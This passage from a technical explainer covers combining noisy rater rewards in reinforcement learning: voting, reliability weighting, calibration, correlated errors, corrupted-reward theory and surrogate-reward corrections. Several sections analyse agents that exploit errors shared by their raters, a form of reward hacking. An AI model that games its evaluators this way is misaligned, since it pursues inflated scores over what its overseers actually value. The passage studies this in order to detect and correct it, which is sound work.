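For binary labels, the median is the same as a majority vote. If three raters each err independently 30% of the time, the vote is wrong when exactly two err (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or when all three do (0.3³ = 2.7%), for a total of 21.6%.

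| Each rater's error rate | Error of 3 raters' vote | Error of 5 raters' vote | Error of 11 raters' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Taking a majority vote reduces the bias from randomly flipped labels, but averaging does not. If raters can only report 0 or 10 and are wrong 30% of the time, the mean score is 7 for finishing and 3 for waiting, however many raters there are. The finish-or-wait agent waits forever whenever the error rate exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%, so it never finishes with these averages. A majority vote of nine raters is still wrong 9.9% of the time, but a vote of eleven is wrong only 7.8% of the time, so the agent finishes. A designer who knows the flip rate can correct the labels directly and doesn't need so many raters.

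Voting increases the error rate where most raters are wrong, as the last row of the table shows. It also doesn't reduce errors when raters all make the same mistakes. If the 30% error rate comes from difficult cases that every rater gets wrong, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single rater. Suppose three raters make independent errors, one 10% of the time and the other two 40% of the time. Their majority vote is wrong 20.8% of the time. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the best rule for independent raters weights each vote by log((1 − e)/e), where e is the rater's error rate. The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the most reliable rater always decides, and the error falls to 10%. A rater who is wrong half the time gets no weight, and one who is wrong 80% of the time gets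 a negative weight, which reverses their votes.

Designers rarely know these error rates, so several research groups have tried to estimate them during training. They all tested their methods on simulated raters.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, trained a Q-learning agent to play Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid. Eight trainers, with accuracies from 20% to 90%, each judged about one action in five as right or wrong. The program combined their judgements with the agent's policy, and each net "right" from a trainer with accuracy C multiplied the odds of that action by C/(1 − C). The program's estimates of the trainers' accuracies converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

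In tests with one trainer at a time, the program estimated the trainer's accuracy, and a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. When the program instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, inaccurate trainers did severe damage. However, the program based its estimates on what the agent had learned from the game's own rewards. A designer whose only rewards come from raters can't estimate accuracy this way.

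Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, did without one. Their program combines the answers, then raises the trust it assigns to trainers who agreed with the result and lowers it for the others. In their first test, each of 50 trainers answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues compared a majority vote, a vote weighted by trust, a Bayesian rule similar to the logarithmic weights above, and a combination that moves from the weighted vote to the Bayesian rule as evidence about the trainers accumulates. The combination was the most accurate in almost all conditions. The majority vote was slightly better only when all trainers were equally accurate and were right less than 75% of the time, because there were then no differences between trainers to learn and errors in the estimated trust only added noise.

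In a second test, five trainers supplied all the rewards for an agent in a ten-by-ten grid. To save effort, the program stored one combined label for each state and action and reused it on later visits. A wrong label therefore biased the reward and could trap the agent in a loop. Guo and colleagues had the program request new labels when confidence in the stored one was low. This brought the agent closer to the best policy when the trainers' average accuracy was between 55% and 90%. Requesting labels after every action took about ten times as many labels and gave worse results in that range.

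Other methods learn a reward function from raters' judgments of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters by how strongly their answers vary together with other raters' answers. If errors are independent, accurate raters tend to agree with one another because they are usually right. The paper simulated 100 crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), and most of the people were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and gained the most when raters differed widely in accuracy. The method requires every rater to answer every question. It can also give too much weight to raters who make the same mistakes, because they agree with one another too.

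*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriTrust-PBRL, a method that doesn't need raters to judge the same behaviour. It learns one reward function for all raters and a trust value for each, and a negative trust value reverses that rater's answers. With three reliable raters and one who always preferred the worse behaviour, a simulated robot arm trained with this method succeeded in about 85% of attempts at a sweeping task. It almost never succeeded when all raters had equal weight. RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method for filtering out suspicious comparisons, reached about half the success rate of TriTrust-PBRL.

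This method works only if reliable raters outnumber opposed ones. Reversing both the reward function and every trust value leaves all predicted answers unchanged, so the data alone can't show which version is right. In simulations with ten raters, the method found the right version about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones. With equal numbers, its success rate was close to chance, and with more opposed than reliable raters, it learned the reverse of the true reward. The starting reward function also had to be small, roughly no larger than a neural network's usual random initialisation. With three reliable raters and one opposed, starting from a larger random function instead of zero reduced the success rate from 100% to 36%. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when people have different legitimate values, reversing a dissenter's answers could override a valid preference.

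Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, estimated the reliability of each answer instead of each rater. Their model, Deep Crowd-BT, bases this estimate on who gave the answer, how others judged the same two pieces of behaviour, and how much the two seem to differ under the current reward estimate. They simulated 2,500 annotators who were right 70% of the time on average and who each judged at most 20 pairs. They then used the learned rewards to train a variant of DQN on stored recordings of four Atari games.

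Deep Crowd-BT gave the best final scores in Seaquest and Enduro. In Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting reached about the same final scores, but more slowly. A simpler version of Deep Crowd-BT with one reliability value per annotator did slightly better than the full model in Breakout but much worse in Seaquest. With only three runs per game, these comparisons are uncertain.

Weighting raters by reliability requires enough answers from each rater. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that adding judges improves a ranking when there are plenty of comparisons, but can make it worse when the total is small, because each judge then contributes too few answers. A designer with a large pool and few ratings per person should therefore use equal weights or work on the reward model instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse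 Human Preferences* (2023) describes a way to do the latter by constraining the reward model's internal representation and combining several models' predictions.

### Calibrating each rater's scale

Some raters rank behaviour correctly but use the scale differently. One may add 2 points to everything, and another may use only the middle of the scale. Giving such a rater less weight wastes good information. Per-rater calibration instead estimates the rater's offset and slope and corrects the scores.

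With few scores per rater, these estimates are themselves noisy. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

A / (A + V)

where A is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1 and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 2. After four scores of behaviour with a known average score, V is 4/4 = 1 and the weight is 0.5, so a rater who seems 1.6 points too generous gets a correction of only 0.8. After 36 scores the weight is 0.9.

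Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A single scale for everyone predicted new scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate scales reduced this to 23.7, and moving them towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Part of this gain came from learning each person's usual level, since that part remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68%, because changing the offset and slope doesn't change the order of one person's scores as long as the slope is positive. The method didn't always transfer to other reward models, and it increased the error in two of three tests on one family of models.

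PEBS predicts what each person will say. A designer who wants rewards for an agent would apply the correction in reverse, removing each rater's departure from the average scale. The designer should keep the average level, because subtracting it can make an agent in an episodic task prefer failure to success.

Calibration also depends on random assignment. In the example where the lenient rater scores all the waiting and the strict rater scores all the finishing, their average scores are 1 and 9 respectively. If we assumed they had seen similar behaviour, we would wrongly conclude that the strict rater was the generous one. Shifting both averages to 5 would then erase the difference between the two actions, and the agent would value waiting forever at 50.

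Comparisons avoid the problem of offsets, because a rater who adds 2 points to everything adds them to both options. Anand found that using comparisons instead of scores raised the limit on a single judge's reliability to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it appeared first than when it appeared second, so the order of presentation has to vary too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that comparisons have an advantage when scores are much more biased than comparisons, but that this advantage isn't guaranteed when both are equally biased. Their analysis covers one-step decisions and assumes that raters' average scores rank the rewards correctly. In a task with several steps, even correctly ranked scores can lead the agent to the wrong policy.

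Neither calibration nor comparisons correct a panel that measures the wrong thing. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) tests this with simulated panels of 20 judges, using a few hundred human labels to relate the judges' scores to human opinion. The error grew only when the judges were nearly identical and measured something different from what the humans valued. When what they measured was unrelated to what the humans valued, the error was about twice as large as with independent judges. When it was the exact opposite, the error did not grow, because the human labels were enough to tell that high scores meant low human opinion.

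## Finding the errors that an average conceals

Suppose nine raters score every step of the finish-or-wait task. Each rater's scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, and all nine score waiting 1.2 points too high on average. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation to 1, so the scores look much more precise. But the mean score for waiting is still 1.2, so its learned value still converges to 12 and the agent never finishes.

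Measuring how much the raters disagree does not reveal a bias they all share, because adding 1.2 to all nine scores leaves the differences between them unchanged.

### What disagreement measures

Suppose each rater's error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an independent part with variance U. The average of k raters then has an error variance of

C + U/k

If we measure disagreement by the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, its expected value is

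U(k − 1)/k

Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the shared part of the error appears only in the first formula. A panel whose raters agree closely can therefore have a less accurate average than one whose raters disagree widely. For example, if nine raters share an error with a standard deviation of 1 and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, their scores typically differ from the average by 0.47, and the average is typically wrong by 1.01. If nine other raters share no error but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, their scores typically differ from the average by 1.89, but the average is typically wrong by only 0.67.

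Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can identify the shared part of the raters' errors from the scores alone, because adding any pattern of numbers to the true rewards and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves every score unchanged.

Treating agreement among reviewers as independent evidence can make a designer very confident in a wrong label. Suppose 80% of labels are right, and reviewers approve a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If the reviews were independent, five approvals would raise the probability that the label is right to 99.9%. But suppose the 30% is an average. A quarter of the wrong labels have some misleading feature, such as a confident tone, and reviewers approve these 90% of the time and the rest only 10% of the time. The probability then never rises above about 94%, however many reviewers approve, because they approve the misleading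 labels as often as the right ones.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when a shared bias persists, the usual calculation can assign a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Their method tracks both explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias. When further reviews cannot distinguish between them, it can request a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by about 5% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately.

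### How much raters' errors overlap

The best measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 of them, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

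Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike. Kim and colleagues also had individual models judge the others' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

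*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such overlap reduces a panel's effective size. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

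The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94% accuracy. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent or to use their votes better. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any of four datasets.

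The models shared errors even when the questions had a clear answer. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. A fourth dataset, in which the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, is closer to the task of scoring an agent. There the panel was worth 1.99 judges, and its vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

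Much less is known about human raters. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three sentence datasets, but this figure comes from drawing labels at random from each item's pool of human answers. Since the most common human answer also counts as correct, the calculation misses mistakes that most people make.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the human raters whose preferences train language models. They suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, but this is a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference rating.

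Their calculations show why the correlation and the bias need separate measurements. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they estimate the panel's preference about as precisely as 48 independent raters would. If raters give 20% of their answers under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting response, the panel's overall preference shifts by 3 points whether the correlation is 0.1 or zero. The correlation affects only how precisely the designer can estimate the preference, including the shift.

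### Why maximising an average favours shared errors

Averaging over raters reduces what an agent can gain from one rater's errors, but not what it can gain from errors that all the raters share. Suppose one of nine raters overrates a confident tone by 3 points, while all nine overrate pausing by 1.2. The first error adds 0.33 to the average score and the second adds 1.2, so an agent trained on the average has more to gain from pausing than from sounding confident.

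The more actions the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one with a large shared error. The table shows how far the highest average score exceeds the true reward of the action that received it. The values are calculated assuming that all actions are equally good and that each rater's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation of 0.39 is Kohli's figure, although it was measured on right and wrong answers, not numerical scores.

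| Actions tried | One rater | Nine independent raters | Nine raters, correlation 0.39 | Unlimited raters, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.84 | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.08 | 2.19 | 2.02 |

With 1,000 actions, the excess falls only from 2.19 with nine correlated raters to 2.02 with an unlimited number, still more than with nine independent raters.

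Afrin and Shihab prove a general bound for choosing the highest-scoring of K options. If v is the variance of the average's error, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected excess is at most

√(2v log K)

plus any error that is the same for every option. For nine correlated raters and 1,000 actions, the square root is 2.51. The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best available option, is at most twice that. If very large errors are more common, the excess can grow faster.

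This resembles maximisation bias, but more training doesn't remove it, because a shared rating error is the same on every visit. Double Q-learning doesn't remove it either, because both of its tables learn the same error. The bound also covers only a single choice. In a longer task, an agent may be able to collect reward from the same error at every step.

### When raters want different things

The examples so far assume that all raters are trying to measure the same true reward. Sometimes they want different outcomes, and neither side is mistaken. Suppose 60% of raters give an action +1 and 40% give it −2, while doing nothing earns 0. The mean is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so an agent trained on the mean rejects the action, even though it would win a majority vote. The mean reflects how strongly raters feel, while a majority vote depends only on how many are on each side. The designer has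 to choose between them, and more data won't show which to use.

The mean also depends on who is on the panel. It is positive when more than two thirds of the raters are supporters. On a panel of five people drawn at random, this requires at least four supporters, which happens 34% of the time. An agent trained by a small fixed panel may therefore accept an action whose population mean is negative.

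People can also gain influence by exaggerating. If the opponents had given −1 instead of −2, the mean would have been +0.2. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton (2000) argues that rewards from different people are not comparable for this reason, and that someone who gives rewards twice as large shouldn't get twice the control. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range would prevent such exaggeration from adding influence, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

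Adding up rewards can leave some people with nothing even when they all use the same scale. In one of Shelton's simulations, two loops share a corridor, and one user rewards the agent for going round the left loop while the other rewards the right. An agent that maximises the sum can keep going round one loop and never serve the other user. Averaging the two users' ideal policies also works badly, because the agent then moves left and right at random in the corridor and rarely completes a loop.

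Shelton's algorithm instead gives each user an equal number of votes to distribute among the states. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no user can do better by changing only their own votes. In the simulation, both users put most of their votes on the state in the middle of the corridor. The agent chose a loop at random there and completed it quickly. If one user left, the agent switched to the other's preferred policy without further training. Standard Q-learning can't produce this behaviour from the summed rewards, because it looks for a single best action in each state. A designer could instead have the agent learn a separate table for each user and switch between them after each loop.

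When raters disagree, the designer can show them each other's reasons to find out whether they have different values or some of them made a mistake. If 30% of the raters gave a low score because they noticed a hidden fault, the others should lower their scores once the fault is pointed out. If both sides accept the same facts and keep their scores, they probably want different things.

### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

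The software agent Cobot had to handle many people's preferences at once. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, and spent most of its time in a busy public room called the Living Room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how it learned from users' rewards between May and October 2000.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, start a conversation in one of four ways, or start a roll call in one of two ways. A roll call was a popular word game in which users joined in if they agreed with a phrase. Anyone could reward or punish Cobot with a command. Cobot also treated some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards or punishments.

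Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about 5%. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it at least 50 times. One person, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, almost a fifth of the 3,171.

Cobot ran a separate learner for each user instead of averaging these rewards, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for the users present. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give three reasons for this design in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. Who was present clearly mattered, and a single learner would have had to learn that. A single learner would also have needed to represent the presence or absence of about 250 people, with fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month to learn from. Finally, separate learners kept the most active trainers from controlling Cobot's behaviour towards everyone else.

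Cobot learned through a variant of a policy-gradient method, in which features of the current situation raised or lowered the probability of each action. Isbell and colleagues also describe Cobot's choices in terms of Q-values, but the method was not standard Q-learning. Cobot is therefore better evidence about how to combine people's rewards than about how Q-learning handles them.

For most users, Cobot learned to choose almost equally among the nine actions, because those users gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time. For User S, another active trainer, it chose comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. When either user was present, its behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences, and it shifted back when they left. A few preferences depended on the situation.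 User O, for example, disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

The average reward fell during the experiment, although Cobot was learning what its trainers liked. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S gave less feedback over time as Cobot's behaviour increasingly matched their preferences.

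This pattern could mislead a Q-learning agent that treats silence as a reward of 0. With a step size of 0.1, a learned immediate reward of 1 falls below 0.1 after 22 unrewarded repetitions. The agent could therefore unlearn an action because people take it for granted. To avoid this, the designer can record silence as missing data and occasionally ask users for a score.

The Cobot experiment shows that separate learners can pick up strong individual preferences from sparse feedback. Isbell and colleagues didn't run a version with pooled rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a single learner would have done. They also note that nobody could replicate the experiment in a community that keeps changing.

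### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

Without outside information, no learning algorithm can reliably tell a good reward from a corrupted one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for rewards between 0 and 1, when any true reward function and any kind of corruption are possible. They define regret as the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment, and show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

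The proof pairs every environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same. Suppose an agent can spend each step in one of two rooms, and it observes a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. These rewards are correct in one world, while in the other the true rewards are 0 and 1 and the corruption swaps them. Since the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves the same way. If it spends all t steps in the first room, its regret is 0 in one world and t in the other. If it divides its time equally, its regret is t/2 in both. No strategy can guarantee a regret below t/2.

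Real raters are not this unpredictable, but limiting the corruption may not help much. Everitt and colleagues describe a set of environments with at most two corrupt states, in which the agent can go anywhere, stay anywhere and find many states with high true rewards. In the worst case, corruption makes the worst state look best and the best state look worst. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the state that looks best and stays there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 on every step. Everitt and colleagues give tabular Q-learning as an example of a method that converges to this behaviour. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly, because its data can't show which states are corrupt.

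An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never finds evidence against an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can escape this problem if it also receives information about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example when a supervisor later evaluates a recording. They call this decoupled feedback. If the information the agent receives is wrong in at most q states, it can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority is right.

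The same argument applies to a panel if we replace states with raters. If no more than two raters ever misjudge the same behaviour, a majority vote of five raters is always right. A bias that all nine raters share violates this condition. Adding more raters with the same bias doesn't restore it, but a single source known to be reliable can.

Knowledge about the true reward can also help. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that nearby states have similar true rewards and that corrupt rewards stand out from their neighbours. Its algorithm finds states whose rewards differ too much from those of nearby states and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates based on the others. In two five-by-five grids, a PPO agent trained on the corrupt rewards earned an average true reward of 48. With the algorithm, it earned 64,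 as much as an agent that saw the true rewards, but it needed about twice as many episodes. The method suits isolated faults, but if raters overrate every careful-looking pause by about the same amount, none of those rewards stands out.

### How to audit a panel of raters

The designer should keep every rating and store it with the rater's identity, the time, the state and the action, along with anything several raters might share, such as instructions, employer or model family. An average can't show which raters agreed or whether their scores changed together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for scores that drift during a work session, or that shift for many raters at once after the instructions change.

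The designer can score a **trusted check set**, a small sample of behaviour, using a slower and more reliable method, such as running the agent's code or waiting for the final outcome. The sample should include ordinary behaviour, actions that the current policy avoids, and the behaviour with the highest average scores, where shared errors are most likely to be large. If the raters are language models, a stronger language model is a poor choice for the trusted method because it may make the same mistakes.

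The check set can also contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions that all 37 language models got wrong. On one question, all 37 gave the same answer, and on six others, 36 did. They gave the same answers because the test was flawed. When a whole panel disagrees with a trusted score in the same way, the designer should check that score again.

Random errors in the trusted scores can also make raters' independent errors look correlated. Suppose nine raters have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the trusted scores have noise with a variance of 0.5. Each trusted score serves as the reference for all nine raters, so its noise looks like an error they share. Their errors will seem to have a correlation of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and the panel will seem equivalent to only about 2.5 independent raters.

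Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two trusted scores for each piece of behaviour. The designer measures one rater's error against the first score and another rater's error against the second, then calculates the covariance between the two errors. If the noise in the two trusted scores is independent, it cancels out of the covariance. Noise in the trusted scores also averages out of the estimated bias, but any bias in them remains.

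An overall average can hide a large error on a rare action, so the designer should estimate the bias separately for each type of state and action, especially for actions that the agent can repeat. The estimate is the average difference between the panel's average and the trusted score. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 for waiting. With 36 checks, the standard error of the estimated bias is 0.25. If the estimate is 1.2, subtracting it from the scores for waiting should leave a bias of no more than about 0.5 in either direction. This is below the threshold of 1, so the agent will finish.

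If the designer tests 40 types and flags every difference larger than two standard errors, about two will be false alarms, so the flagged types are worth checking again on new samples. When there are too few trusted scores for each type, a statistical model can share information between types. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* uses many automatic ratings to learn which tasks and AI systems resemble each other, then fits a small number of human labels to that pattern. With as little as 10% of the human labels, it recovered the human rankings of AI systems within individual categories. But because the model learns the pattern from the automatic ratings alone, it may miss a quality that affects none of them.

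The designer can divide the raters at random, or by employer, model family or user group, and compare policies trained on each part. Training several agents on each part shows how much the policies vary by chance. If policies from different parts differ by more than that, their differences are worth examining, because the raters may have different biases or want different things.

Even if agents trained on each half of the panel learn the same policy, the raters may share a bias. Suppose one half scores waiting 1.3 too high and the other scores it 1.1 too high. Agents trained on either half will wait forever. The first half's scores give this policy a return of 13, the second half's give it 11, and the trusted scores give it 0. Comparing the two halves with each other reveals only the difference of 2, but comparing them with the trusted scores also reveals the error of 11 that they share.

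## Correcting reward labels that are sometimes flipped

Many reward labels have only two values, such as pass and fail. Random flips bias these labels rather than adding zero-mean noise, because a flip can only lower a high reward or raise a low one. If the designer knows how often each kind of flip happens, a simple formula removes this bias.

### How flips change the average reward

Call the two reward levels r₊ (high) and r₋ (low). Let e₊ be the probability that a true r₊ arrives as r₋, and e₋ the probability that a true r₋ arrives as r₊. When the true reward is r₊, the mean observed reward is (1 − e₊)r₊ + e₊r₋. When it is r₋, the mean is (1 − e₋)r₋ + e₋r₊. One formula covers both cases:

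mean observed reward = J × true reward + k

where J = 1 − e₊ − e₋ and k = e₋r₊ + e₊r₋.

If the flip rates are the same for every state and action, and J is positive, multiplying every reward by J leaves the best policy unchanged. The constant k acts like uniform leniency or strictness, so it can change the best policy only if the agent's behaviour affects episode length.

In the finish-or-wait task, the reward levels are 10 and 0, so k is 10e₋. The observed value of waiting forever is 10e₋/(1 − 0.9) = 100e₋, and that of finishing is 10(1 − e₊). The agent therefore waits once e₋ exceeds (1 − e₊)/10. It still finishes when raters miss half of all finishes, provided they never credit a wait, but it waits forever if raters recognise every finish and wrongly credit more than 10% of waits.

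The constant k also depends on the reward levels. With levels of +1 and −1 and equal flip rates, k is zero, so the flips only shrink the rewards. With the same levels but e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0, k is −0.3, which penalizes every step and can make the agent end an episode too soon.

If the flip rates add up to 1, J is zero. Both true rewards then produce the same mix of labels, so the agent can't learn from them which reward is which. If the rates add up to more than 1, J is negative, and the lower true reward gets the higher label on average. In a task with episodes of fixed length, the policy with the highest observed return then has the lowest true return.

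Flip rates that differ between actions can change which policy appears best, even when episodes have a fixed length. Suppose one action truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%. If raters flip 30% of the labels for the better action and none for the other, the observed success rates are 62% and 70%, and the agent picks the worse action.

### The surrogate reward

To undo the flips, the training program can subtract k from each observed reward and divide by J. Wang and colleagues call the result the surrogate reward. It has one value for each label:

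- an observed r₊ becomes [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / J
- an observed r₋ becomes [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / J

For example, let the levels be +1 and −1, with e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0, so J is 0.7. An observed +1 becomes (1 + 0.3)/0.7 = 1.857, and an observed −1 becomes −0.7/0.7 = −1. When the true reward is +1, the agent receives 1.857 on 70% of visits and −1 on the rest, which averages 1.3 − 0.3 = 1. When the true reward is −1, it always receives −1. Both averages match the true rewards, but the correction raises the variance for a true +1 from 0.84 to 1.71.

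Wang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the true action values under the usual conditions on the step size. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because the flip rates are the kind of outside information an agent needs under that theorem. The formula also works when J is negative, because dividing by a negative number undoes the reversal of the labels.

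The correction can't add information, because it multiplies both the difference between two actions' mean rewards and the standard deviation by 1/J. The table shows the effect on finish-or-wait when the two flip rates are equal. The last column shows how many labels each action needs for the true gap of 1 between finishing and waiting to equal two standard errors, if the agent uses plain averages.

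| Flip rate | Mean observed reward (finish, wait) | Surrogate for an observed 10 and 0 | Standard deviation of the surrogate | Labels per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9, 1 | 11.25, −1.25 | 3.75 | 57 |
| 20% | 8, 2 | 13.3, −3.3 | 6.7 | 180 |
| 30% | 7, 3 | 17.5, −7.5 | 11.5 | 530 |
| 40% | 6, 4 | 30, −20 | 24.5 | 2,400 |
| 45% | 5.5, 4.5 | 55, −45 | 49.7 | 10,000 |

At a flip rate of 30%, a majority vote needed eleven raters per visit for the agent to finish. With the surrogate reward, one rater per visit is sufficient if there are enough visits.

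The designer can also mix the surrogate reward with the raw one. This lowers the variance but brings back part of the bias.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to training agents on computer tasks. A model judges from images whether the agent completed its task, and the paper treats these verdicts as labels that are sometimes flipped, correcting them before passing them to PPO. *CleanRM* (2026) applies the formula to a reward model's training loss instead of to the rewards, with flip rates that vary by example.

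### Rewards with more than two levels

With M reward levels, two flip rates are not enough. The designer needs a confusion matrix C, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a true reward of level i arrives as level j. If R lists the true levels and R̂ lists the surrogate values, the means are right when R = C R̂, so

R̂ = C⁻¹ R

Suppose the reward levels are −1, 0 and +1. Raters report a true −1 or +1 as 0 on 20% of visits, and report a true 0 as −1 on 10% of visits and as +1 on another 10%. Solving the three equations gives surrogate values of −1.25, 0 and +1.25. The mean surrogate reward for a true +1 is then 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.

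The calculation requires the matrix C to be invertible, meaning that its determinant, det(C), is not zero. For two reward levels, the determinant is 1 minus the sum of the two flip rates. J. Wang and colleagues prove that the surrogate reward needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as true rewards would. This factor is 6.25 if both flip rates are 30%, and 100 if both are 45%. The proof assumes that the program can sample any state and action at any time, which may be possible in a simulator but is not possible on a robot.

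For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals represent the rewards more precisely but require estimating a larger matrix.

### Estimating the flip rates

When the flip rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them during training. The program stores the labels it has received for each state and action, and treats the most common one as the true reward. It counts how often labels differ from these presumed true rewards across all states and actions, and uses the resulting matrix in the formula. It updates the estimate as new labels arrive. In a small test where the flip rates changed three times, the program followed the changes by keeping only recent labels.

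The method works only under several conditions:

- **The true reward must be the same on every visit.** If an action truly pays 10 on 70% of visits and 0 on the rest, the program takes the true variation for flips.
- **The right label must be the most common one.** With two levels, flip rates must stay below 50%.
- **Each state and action needs several labels.** If both flip rates are 30% and each pair has only three labels, the average estimate is 21%, because the vote sometimes sides with the errors. With eleven labels, it is about 29%.
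- **States that share a matrix must have the same flip rates.** The program can keep a separate matrix for each state, but each matrix then has far fewer labels behind it.

Underestimating the flip rate can leave enough bias to change what the agent does. If 30% of the rewards in finish-or-wait are flipped but the program corrects for only 21%, the mean surrogate reward is 8.4 for finishing and 1.55 for waiting. Waiting forever is then worth 15.5, so the agent still never finishes.

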